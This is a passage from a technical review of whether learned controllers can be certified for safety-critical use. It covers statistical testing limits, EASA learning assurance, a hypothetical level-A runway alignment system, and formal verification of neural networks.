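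Real programs resemble the second case. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli analyzed an experimental program in which one early correction cut failures from 98% of inputs to 11%, while a later one cut them only from 0.12% to 0.08%. From this trend, they estimated that the program would need 23 corrections to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, and that testers would wait about 340,000 years to find the last of those faults. For five other programs, the estimated waits ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Extrapolating this far is unreliable, but the estimates would have to be too high by a factor of thousands for the test to be practical.

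All these calculations assume that the software stays the same. A correction can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nothing limits how much worse the new fault may be. They saw no way to gain confidence in the correction except to run the program for a long time again. With handwritten code, an engineer can at least show which lines have changed and argue that the others do not depend on them. Retraining may change every weight in a network, and D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed used in training could alter a network's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

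Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of driverless cars, wrote in the 2025 mailing-list discussion that every software update and every change in the cars' surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. He suggested that updates might be weekly. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would cover about 420,000 miles in a week, so collecting 275 million miles between updates would take some 65,000 cars running nonstop. Miles driven before an update count only as far as engineers can show, with other evidence, that the new version behaves like the old one.

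### What today's critics add

Koopman also denies that a low overall death rate would be enough. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that driverless cars cut annual US road deaths from about 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He expects the public to reject that outcome, and wants limits on the risk to particular groups as well as on the total. Each extra limit makes the statistics harder, because there are fewer miles and accidents from which to estimate a subgroup's rate.

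He asks that driverless cars meet several standards together, including defensive driving and obedience to traffic law, but does not conclude that they must stay off the road. *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) reports that at a conference in June 2026 he called it a misunderstanding "that testing gets you safety" and said that many people in AI don't understand safety assurance.

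Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs the autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, goes further. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025), she proposes keeping generative AI, such as large language models, out of every safety-critical system until researchers can reliably predict its fabricated answers and developers have access to real-world test sites. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), she rejects its use in nuclear reactors. Her proposal does not cover all machine learning. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026), she prefers strict testing and governance of AI-enabled weapons to outright bans, but still calls generative AI highly unsuitable for them.

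Two parts of her case are weaker than the rest. Much of her 2025 evidence on reasoning comes from GPT-4, a model from 2023, whose success rates on route planning (10 to 15% in one study) are a poor guide to current models. She also treats neural networks in general as random, though frozen ones need not be. Neither problem undermines her demand that engineers be able to predict a system's errors before trusting it with lives, because a model can become far more accurate without anyone being able to say where its remaining errors lie. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, George Pappas also judges that machine learning does not yet reach the reliability expected in safety-critical applications.

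### Ordinary software did not pass this test either

An obvious objection is that aviation authorities never required three billion hours of testing for handwritten software. Britain approved the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on digital flight controls, even though the head of avionics at the Civil Aviation Authority admitted, according to *Design for Validation*, that his agency could not fully verify its software. The DO-178 standard attaches no failure rate to software because, according to an early edition quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, no available method could confirm one with enough confidence. They thought this unsatisfactory because, in their reading, the authorities required a very low failure rate and then accepted evidence that could not establish it. In 2011 they complained that others were citing their argument to defend the standard.

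The authorities relied on the design instead. Littlewood and Strigini list the features that can justify trust in a new product before it enters service: a well-understood theory that predicts its behaviour, a simple layout, small changes from proven designs, and separation of the critical functions from everything else. They consider these features weaker support for software than for other engineering, but a programmer can at least aim for all of them.

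A neural network is not simple, no theory predicts its answer to an unfamiliar image, and a small amount of extra training can change its behaviour in unintended ways. *Safety*, a textbook chapter, adds that learned models have no meaningful functional specification, so engineers may be unable to say what a correct answer would be. Engineers can still separate the model from the rest of the system, so the chapter treats it as an unreliable component around which they must build a safe system.

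The sceptics' stronger argument is that the safety record of inspected software does not extend to learned controllers. Airliners with inspected software have proved acceptably safe over decades of service, but nobody inspected learned controllers in the same way. An authority that approved programs without statistical proof cannot consistently refuse a network merely for lacking that proof, though it can refuse one that lacks the other evidence too. Whether a different kind of examination could replace reading the code remains open.

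### Counting what engineers already know

By the time a car goes on the road, people know more about it than how far it has driven. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines this earlier evidence with test miles using conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can honestly supply. The conservative version needs only one or two statements from the assessor, and then uses the least favourable set of probabilities that agrees with them.

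Suppose design reviews and simulations have made an assessor 90% confident that a car will cause no more than one death per billion miles. The assessor wants to be 95% confident of a much weaker claim, that it will cause no more than one death per 100 million miles. In the least favourable case, the car causes either exactly one death per billion miles or slightly more than one per 100 million. The second rate is only slightly above the limit because a much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone early in the test.

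The car then drives 100 million miles without a death. The good car had a 90% chance of doing so and the bad one a 37% chance, so the assessor's confidence becomes

(0.9 × 0.90) / (0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 96%.

About 83 million miles would have been enough to reach 95% confidence, compared with 300 million for an assessor who counts only the miles. But the number depends on the assessor's initial confidence. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 330 million miles, because the method assumes the worst about everything the assessor has left unstated.

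The same method is almost no help for airliners. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that catastrophes occur less than once in ten billion flight hours. Flying 10,000 hours without a catastrophe would raise the assessor's confidence that the rate is below one in a billion by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Strigini (2025), who has contributed to this line of research since 1993, concludes from it in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

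One possible source of that earlier confidence is the developer's track record, for which Littlewood and Strigini give a formula. If all n earlier products of a method succeeded, and the observer began with no opinion, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes out of eight, and success means that each product stayed within the one-in-a-billion limit, which only a very long service record could show. Learned flight controllers have no such history. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, so they regard evidence from operation as even more important.

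### Why two networks are not twice as safe

Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining less reliable parts. Butler and Finelli work through a system in which three separately written programs vote once a second, and each fails on one run in a million. If the failures are independent, two programs fail together on about three runs in a trillion, and the system's chance of failing in a given hour is about one in 90 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 90.

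Testing can't easily show which figure is right. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 10,000 hours and a joint failure occurs once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed independence would claim one joint failure in about 33 million hours, which is more than 300 times too optimistic.

Experiments give good reason to expect joint failures. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found joint failures common enough to rule out independence at the 99% confidence level. Shared mistakes are one cause. Littlewood and Strigini describe another: some inputs are harder than others, which would produce joint failures even if the programmers had nothing in common. Suppose 1% of camera images are hard, and each of two networks fails on a random half of those and on no others. Each network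 fails on 0.5% of images, so independence would predict a joint failure on 0.0025%. But both fail on a quarter of the hard images, or 0.25% of the total, which is a hundred times the predicted rate and only half the failure rate of a single network.

Redundancy works better when the second channel is of a different kind from the first. Littlewood and Strigini suggest in their 2011 paper that proofs and inspections are best understood as evidence that a program is perfect, meaning that it contains no faults. Some programs are small enough for that to be plausible. If a network fails on one demand in 10,000, and engineers are 99.9% sure that a simple backup is perfect, they can multiply the network's failure rate by the 0.1% chance that the backup is imperfect and claim that both fail on no more than one demand in ten million. They can multiply these figures because a perfect backup does not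 fail even on inputs that are hard for the network. But their confidence in the backup depends on being able to inspect it, so a second large network could not take its place.

### Which uses the argument excludes

Most machines don't need to be nearly as reliable as one failure in a billion hours. At 25 miles per hour, the US death rate for human drivers is one death in about 3.7 million hours, about 270 times the rate that aviation allows for a catastrophic failure. Under British nuclear guidance from around 1991, designers could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and the rest of the protection had to come from separate equipment. About 30,000 failure-free demands are enough to support a claim of one failure in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini thought that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk in surgery, where people often make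 mistakes.

A system that just meets aviation's limit on catastrophic failures still has about a 10% chance of causing at least one in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to an estimate that Littlewood and Strigini cite. If the limit were a hundred times looser, that system could be expected to cause about ten, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Under this argument, a learned controller cannot be certified when its error alone could cause a catastrophe, no simpler and independently trusted system would prevent it, and the permitted failure rate is too low for any feasible test to confirm. This excludes a network with sole authority over an airliner's control surfaces or over the decision to shut down a reactor. Level B functions are borderline, since a hundred units would have to run for 34 years without failure. Testing can confirm the failure rates permitted at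 levels C and D, provided the tests represent real use and the software does not change. Cummings's wider ban on generative AI also requires the premise that unpredictable errors are unacceptable even where testing can show they are rare enough.

This view does not rule out self-driving cars in principle, because a large fleet will eventually drive enough miles to show whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do. Test miles alone cannot show this before the fleet is large. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society might set less demanding requirements for some systems early in their service life, and they describe this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, not a technical one.

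## The view that a controlled training process can earn approval

Aviation regulators and much of the aerospace industry believe that examining how a neural network was developed can substitute for reading its code. Nobody can learn much from a network's weights, but an authority can inspect how engineers chose the data, trained the network and tested the result. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives EASA's definition, which requires planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the resulting model meets its requirements and copes with inputs it did not train on.

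The idea has a precedent in ordinary software, where approval under DO-178C depends on how the engineers worked rather than on a measured failure rate.

### From the operating domain to the aircraft

Engineers often draw the development of a conventional system as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side by testing larger and larger parts against those requirements. EASA's process adds a second V for the data and the model, forming a W. EASA developed it in a joint study with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes camera-based aids for pilots.

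Suppose a maker wants approval for a network that estimates a small aircraft's distance from the runway centreline. The maker's engineers first define the operational design domain, which covers the runways, light, weather, speeds and camera positions. They also assess what could happen if the estimate is wrong or missing, which sets the design assurance level. This step produces three pieces of evidence: a list of conditions with their limits, a hazard assessment and a performance requirement, such as the largest permitted error in metres.

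They then use the domain to specify which conditions the images must show, how accurate the labels must be and which sources are acceptable. They use separate images for training, tuning and the final test. Each dataset then has a specification and a history, so an auditor who sees a strange output can trace it to the images that led to it.

Before training, the engineers check that the data are complete and representative. Complete data cover every part of the domain, while representative data contain its conditions in roughly the proportions the aircraft will meet. Representative data may include very few images of a rare and dangerous condition, so engineers may have to add more. The evidence consists of counts and statistics for each condition, a list of gaps, and expert judgements about whether the gaps matter.

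The evidence from training consists mainly of records of the software, settings and data version used to produce each model. EASA prefers manufacturers to rely as little as possible on the training software and to focus on the frozen model that will fly. A manufacturer that wants certification credit for the training software must also qualify it.

The engineers next verify the trained model. They measure its error on independent test data, and its response to noise, odd inputs and conditions at the edge of the domain. EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a calculated limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on its training data. Suppose an image counts as a failure when the estimate is off by more than a set tolerance, and a network with p weights, each stored in 32 bits, trains on n independent images. A textbook bound then holds with 95% confidence:

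failure rate on new images ≤ failure rate in training + √((22.2p + 3) / 2n).

The margin of error on the failure rate allows for the number of different networks that training could have produced. With 2,300 weights and 180,000 images, the margin is 38 percentage points. With two million weights it exceeds 1,000 points, which is meaningless because a failure rate cannot exceed 100%. *MLEAP*, a study for EASA by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024), tested several sharper bounds on aviation tasks. These were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. A separate test set gives a much smaller margin, about 0.8 points for 26,000 independent images. All these figures hold only if the new images come from the same source as the old ones.

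Finally, engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which has far less capacity than the machines used for training. They may, for example, store each weight with fewer digits. They must document every such change and show that it does not degrade the model, typically by running both versions on the same inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that engineers can judge this only after installing the model in the wider system. If the maker later changes the processor, it must determine which evidence to produce again. The ordinary software and hardware standards cover the rest of the installation, and the engineers then test the complete system against its original requirements.

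EASA also asks makers to explain a model's outputs to the people who use and inspect it.

### Levels of authority

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they decide for themselves. The levels below follow the summary in EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. There is also a level 0 for systems that process information with no link to a decision.

| AI level | Role of the system | Example |
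|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supports a person's perception, analysis or decision | Suggests a cruising altitude |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers after touchdown, and a pilot can override it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Steers after touchdown with nobody able to override it |

These levels describe a system's authority, whereas design assurance levels A to E depend on the harm a failure could do. A system that only advises could still have a high assurance level if crews had no other way to notice its mistakes.

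EASA's first guidance covered AI levels 1 and 2. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency as saying it will initially accept no learned components at assurance levels A or B, and at other levels only networks that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze. A maker also cannot claim a lower assurance level for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

### A runway alignment system at level A

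The most detailed attempt to extend this kind of argument to level A is *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026), an FAA report by researchers at GE. They had already applied their method to a level D function and wanted a harder case. They chose an imaginary system that steers an aircraft to the runway centreline after touchdown, which could help if the pilots were incapacitated. They assigned it to level A because a failure could destroy the aircraft even if someone was there to override the system.

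The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each feeds its own perception unit, which contains a filter and a neural network. The filter blocks images unlike the training data. The network uses the remaining images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the line. A flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

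For the network, Paul and colleagues used public data that other researchers had collected in a flight simulator. The images show one runway, at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, from one camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna. The dataset has 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images, split between morning, afternoon, overcast and night conditions. The network's developers had cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose and shrunk each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels to keep the network simple, and it has only about 2,300 weights.

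The table gives the error on test images, as the mean squared error of the two estimates combined. Lower is better.

| Test images | Network trained on that condition only | Network trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Overcast | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Night | 21.6 | 15.7 |

Paul and colleagues chose the network trained on all four conditions and interpret its results as showing that it can generalise across them. But the test included only conditions it had been trained on. The networks trained only on morning, afternoon or overcast images better indicate how a network performs in a new condition. Their errors on night images were 21 to 67 times as large as on the condition they were trained on.

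The chosen network's night results are also poor in absolute terms. If all of its night error were in position, it would be about 4 metres, far outside Boeing's 1.5-metre limit for taxiing. A maker could exclude night landings from the operating domain, but an emergency system may be needed at night.

The researchers then listed failures at three levels of the design and traced how those lower down could lead to those above.

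| Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No lateral steering | Aircraft cannot land safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | Aircraft cannot land safely |
| Perception units together | No correction data from any of the three | Flight management system may find no path to the centreline |
| Perception units together | Dangerously misleading corrections | Flight management system may choose a wrong path |
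| Single network | Common noise or distortion missing from the training data | Wrong estimates |
| Single network | Inputs change over time, for example after sensor recalibration | Filter rejects the image, so no estimate |

They classed the first four as catastrophic and noted that the list is incomplete. The last two rows present a dilemma for the filter's designer, because a strict filter may reject the images from all three cameras at once and leave the aircraft without guidance, while a lenient one lets through images that the network may misread.

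The requirements came from the hazards. The perception units must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline during approach and landing, and the network must do so whenever it receives a filtered image. Neither requirement sets a permitted error or covers the distance from the centreline. A third requirement is that the training data include every known variation, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions. This would not have covered the shadow that confused Boeing's network, because nobody knew about that variation until the tests. Paul and colleagues call the data requirement notional and do not assess its quality.

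### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Paul and colleagues organise their case around the Overarching Properties, three general properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval for software that existing standards don't suit. A product is acceptable if its maker can show that it has all three. The GE method applies these properties to the network and its filter, and the existing standards to conventional parts.

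Intent means that the requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the product to do. To argue this for a network, engineers must also show that the requirements can be verified, that the training data suit the foreseeable operating conditions, and that the data contain no wrong or malicious examples.

Correctness means that the product meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions. Engineers have to show this with evidence about the training process and with tests of both the trained network and the version installed on the aircraft. Paul and colleagues want the final tests to use data that the developers never see, because developers who know the test may tune the network to pass it. Images must also be processed the same way in training, testing and flight, or the test results may no longer apply.

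Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond its requirements does no unacceptable harm. An inspector can search a handwritten program for code that serves no requirement. Nobody can pick out the equivalent part of a network, so Paul and colleagues argue from the hazards. They list every behaviour of the network that could contribute to a hazard for the aircraft, including an ordinary wrong answer to an ordinary image, and count each one as a failure. Each failure must have a remedy, either in the network's own requirements or in the system that receives its output. If the list is complete and every remedy works, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

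The innocuity argument is valid, but it depends on a complete list of failures, and Paul and colleagues concede that completeness is hard to prove for systems operating in the real world. The argument therefore replaces the problem of foreseeing how the network will behave with the problem of foreseeing every failure that belongs on the list.

The remedy for wrong answers is also weaker than level A requires. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Two networks that agree on a wrong position would not trigger the announcement, and networks trained on similar images may well fail together, particularly at night, when all three cameras face poor light. Paul and colleagues do not specify how long a cycle lasts. The aircraft would roll for one second before the announcement at ten cycles a second, but for ten seconds at one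 cycle a second, the rate at which the training images were recorded. Even after the announcement, nobody on board could take over the steering.

Paul and colleagues present redundancy as a simple illustration, and they leave several large questions open. They ask how engineers can:

- define an abnormal image well enough to design the filter;
- put a number on a network's probability of failure;
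- test whether data represent a complex environment;
- detect a network's failures in flight.

An applicant would need most of those answers to support the three arguments, so the GE work is a template for a level A case, not an example of a successful one.

### Trials, draft rules and approvals

Daedalean studied the approach using products it was developing and hoped to sell, whereas the GE researchers had built their argument around a hypothetical system. Its first project with EASA examined a visual landing guidance system and the second a visual traffic detector, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. The second ended in May 2021 with a 136-page report on topics the first had left out, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021). Neither project was itself an approval. In 2022 the FAA published its own 140-page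 report on landing guidance for small aircraft, the main result of joint research with Daedalean.

EASA has set out its expectations in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers AI levels 1 and 2. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not definitive, and can apply them to a particular project while formal rules are being prepared. In June 2026 the agency released a proposed Issue 03, which adds level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. The comment period closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026).

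Formal rulemaking began on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act. It proposes general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that public comments had closed in March 2026 and that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses on 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular fields of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) gave 2026 as its planned date.

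The joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE had planned to publish it in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. In late October, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The first edition will exclude reinforcement learning and anything above level C.

The FAA has started with individual applications instead of general rules. Under its roadmap, makers use existing safety processes where they are adequate, begin with frozen networks in low-risk functions, and move to more critical functions as experience accumulates. Uncrewed aircraft and cargo flights can provide some of that experience. When a feature is too new for the existing rules, the FAA and the maker agree in an "issue paper" on what evidence will show compliance.

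Collins Aerospace has obtained such an agreement for a small neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, and the function is at level D. The FAA accepted a method of showing compliance, which is an important step but not the same as approving a product for flight. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, therefore go a little too far in regarding this as proof that existing processes can certify learned functions.

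Predicted dates for a first European approval have passed without a public announcement. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, expected approval of Daedalean's traffic detector by early 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway overrun warnings as a likely first use, followed by traffic detection. By early December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA appeared to have announced approval of a learned function for flight at any level.

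### Whether a good process shows a safe product

The FAA doubts that a controlled training process justifies approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the agency's concern that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on development and too little on the resulting model. The FAA expects makers to set requirements for measurable properties of the finished model, such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and behaviour outside the operating domain, and then to show that the installed system meets them.

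A controlled training process can still produce networks that behave differently in new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network that differed only in their random seed, and the copies varied in how well they handled pixelated images. An audit of the process would have rated every copy the same. Recording the seed identifies which copy a maker has produced, but it doesn't show how that copy will behave in untested conditions.

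Defenders can answer that learning assurance never relies on records alone. SAE International and EUROCAE's draft also requires the model to meet performance thresholds, and treats the frozen model as software that is either correct and qualified or neither. Process checks can also catch faults that tests of the finished product miss. For instance, an audit of the labels can reveal that the same mislabelled images appear in the training and test data, an error the test score cannot reveal because the network may score well by repeating it.

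The comparison with DO-178C is less reassuring than it looks, because reviewers can read the code of ordinary software and find mistakes that a disciplined process let through. Learning assurance produces well-documented data and a set of weights, which reviewers can't check for mistakes in the same way. Airlines have also used software developed under successive editions of DO-178 for decades, while learning assurance has no record in airline service.

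A controlled training process could have required data from more times of day, which would probably have helped Boeing's taxiing network, as retraining on more varied images did. But nobody would have thought to require images of the aircraft's own shadow. Only tests of the whole system revealed that problem, and those tests are evidence about the product rather than the training process.

The regulators' caution about levels A and B fits this assessment. At levels C and D, a maker can combine process evidence with enough testing to confirm the permitted failure rate, if the tests are realistic. At levels A and B, that testing would take decades or far longer, so nearly all the confidence would have to come from process evidence, and no one has shown that it can.

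### Whether anyone can show that data are complete

Every later step of learning assurance depends on the data. Galibert and colleagues reviewed more than 80 publications and tools for judging whether data is complete and representative, and identified more than 15 factors that affect this. They tried the most promising methods first on small datasets and then on aviation tasks. None of the methods could isolate even a few of the factors. They described the results as "fuzzy", and experts had to interpret them carefully. They still found the methods useful for organising an assessment, and rejected few of them.

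Part of the difficulty is the number of possible combinations of conditions. Suppose ten features of a scene matter, such as the sun's height, cloud, rain and the wear on the runway markings, and engineers divide each into five bands. There are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. The GE example's 179,327 training images could cover fewer than 2% of them, even if each showed a different combination. Covering every pair of bands from different features is much easier, because there are only 1,125 pairs. But Boeing's shadow problem required at least a clear sky, an afternoon sun and an aircraft at the right angle to it, so a dataset could contain every pair and still lack that case.

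More images can fill the gaps in a list of combinations, but they cannot show that the list contains every feature that matters, because engineers choose the features before they know what the network will respond to. Galibert and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers use the operating domain to decide what to collect at the start, then use the trained model's errors to find what they missed. This method finds only the omissions that cause errors in a test.

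Completeness is a more realistic goal when the inputs are a few numbers. One of Galibert and colleagues' test cases is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones in which a network reproduces large tables. Engineers can compare the network with every table entry, though inputs between entries need a further argument. They can also check Collins's altitude adviser on any input, because the conventional algorithm it replaces gives the right answer. Engineers have no such table or algorithm for checking a system that uses camera images of a runway.

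## The view that proof and runtime limits can make up for an unpredictable controller

Checking a collision-avoidance network against the tables it replaces leaves gaps, because an aircraft in flight is nearly always between two table entries. Many computer scientists and control engineers believe that mathematics can close such gaps. In their view, nobody needs to foresee everything a learned controller will do, as long as someone can guarantee that it stays within a safe boundary. Formal verification provides this guarantee in advance, by proving that a network, or the whole machine it controls, satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a stated range. Runtime assurance provides it during operation, using a simple monitor that switches control to a trusted backup before the network can break a safety limit.

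Proof and runtime limits both respond to the sceptics' strongest points. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, so it does not matter how rarely a condition occurs, and a runtime monitor can be simple enough for an inspector to read. The dispute is about how much of a real machine's task these limits can capture.

### Proving a property by hand

Verification starts from a property of the form "for every input in this box, the output stays in this set", where the box is a lower and an upper limit on each input.

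Suppose a tiny network steers an aircraft along a runway. Its input x is the aircraft's distance to the left of the centreline in metres, and its output y is the steering angle to the right in degrees. It has two neurons, a and b, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero:

a = max(0, x + 1)
b = max(0, x − 1)
y = a − b − 1

Engineers want to prove that the steering angle never exceeds 1.5 degrees in either direction while the aircraft is within 2 metres of the line. The simplest method, interval bounds, follows the whole range of x through the network. As x runs from −2 to 2, a lies between 0 and 3 and b between 0 and 1, so the angle must lie between 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 and 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the 1.5-degree limit, because the upper bound combines the largest a with the smallest b, and no single value of x produces both.

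A procedure called branch and bound tightens the limits by cutting the box into pieces and repeating the calculation on each.

| Range of x | a | b | Limits on y | Within 1.5 degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 2 | Not shown |
| −2 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 to 0 | Proved |
| 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | Not shown |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 to 1 | Proved |
| 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | Not shown |

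Only the piece from 1 to 2 remains. Both neurons pass their inputs through unchanged there, so the network reduces to y = (x + 1) − (x − 1) − 1 = 1. The angle is exactly 1 degree throughout, which completes the proof. Modern tools carry linear formulas like this one through the network instead of plain ranges, so they need far fewer pieces. They also search for an input that breaks the property, because one counterexample disproves it.

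The number of pieces can still be enormous. Each neuron either passes its value on or replaces it with zero, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Tools rule out most of them in large groups, but no known method is fast for every network.

### From Reluplex to current tools

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu became the standard test for these methods. Its lookup tables took up about two gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce them in a few megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Engineers can write requirements in terms of these numbers. For example, if another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead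 and approaching fast, the network must not advise "clear of conflict".

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties with a program called Reluplex. It treated a network as a set of linear equations plus one extra rule for each neuron. It first solved the equations without enforcing all of the neurons' rules, then repaired the violations one at a time. It considered a neuron's two cases separately only when repairs kept failing. Some properties held, and for others Reluplex found inputs that violated them.

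Those runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same problems are now easy. The competition paired the ten properties with the 45 networks in 186 combinations and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools settled all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. Counterexamples are also useful to a manufacturer, because each gives the exact encounter in which the network breaks a requirement.

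Over the whole main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Property | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Limits on the advice | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for small control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate holds in every state | 12 of 12 |
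| Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | Changes in sensor readings have a limited effect in the right direction | 62 of 62 |
| Drawing a car at a requested distance | 500,000 to 68 million | The distance in the image matches the request | 20 of 21 |
| Sorting photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |

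A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest car-drawing networks have many times more parameters than the photograph classifiers, but only five of their inputs can vary, compared with 3,072 for the classifiers.

Proofs about images are also narrow. In one set of problems, the networks had to keep recognising objects in a room while the camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by 0.00025 degrees. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a rotation of 4 degrees, 16,000 times as large, made driving models fail junction turns. Another set of problems used a simplified object detector that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has about a seventieth as many parameters as the driving model Alpamayo 1.5.

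Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly label well over 90% of one set of small photographs. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained for verification that labelled 83.5% correctly. For 66% of the photographs, a tool could prove that the label would stay correct even if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of full brightness. A similar network, trained to withstand changes four times as large, labelled 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%. A provable network that misses more pedestrians would be a poor choice for a car.

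An authority would also have to trust the tool that produced the proof. The organisers recorded wrong or unsupported answers from 8 of the 13 tools, although most of these answers came from one entrant with a faulty output routine and only one came from the winner. A false "proved" is worse than no answer, because engineers would stop looking for the fault. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to write out its proof in a form a separate program can check. An inspector could then examine that small checker and ignore how the tool works or who wrote it. This would help with tools such as Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant and which came second with no recorded errors.

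Many verification methods also treat numbers as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds them. A property proved to hold by only a tiny margin may therefore fail on the aircraft.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are quantities that engineers already use to describe danger. A car's camera, by contrast, supplies pixel values, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a pedestrian, so "recognise every pedestrian" cannot be stated formally and proved.

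Researchers usually prove only that no small change to the pixels of one labelled photograph alters its label. Such a proof covers that photograph and its near copies, but not a photograph of the same person in a different coat. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that even a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel. Pixel limits wide enough to include that turn would also admit so many meaningless images that nobody could prove anything useful.

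One way round this is to have a second network generate the controller's camera images. A competition problem does this for an aircraft taxiing system. The inputs become the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings, so engineers can again state requirements in metres and degrees. But the proof then covers only images that the second network can generate. If that network's training images did not include the shadow that confused Boeing's taxiing system, the proof would not cover it.

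Estornell and colleagues avoid the drawing network by calculating from geometry how each object moves across the image. This gives true limits on what the controller can see, which they have demonstrated on three simple simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. To do the same for a street, engineers would need a geometric description of everything that might appear in it.

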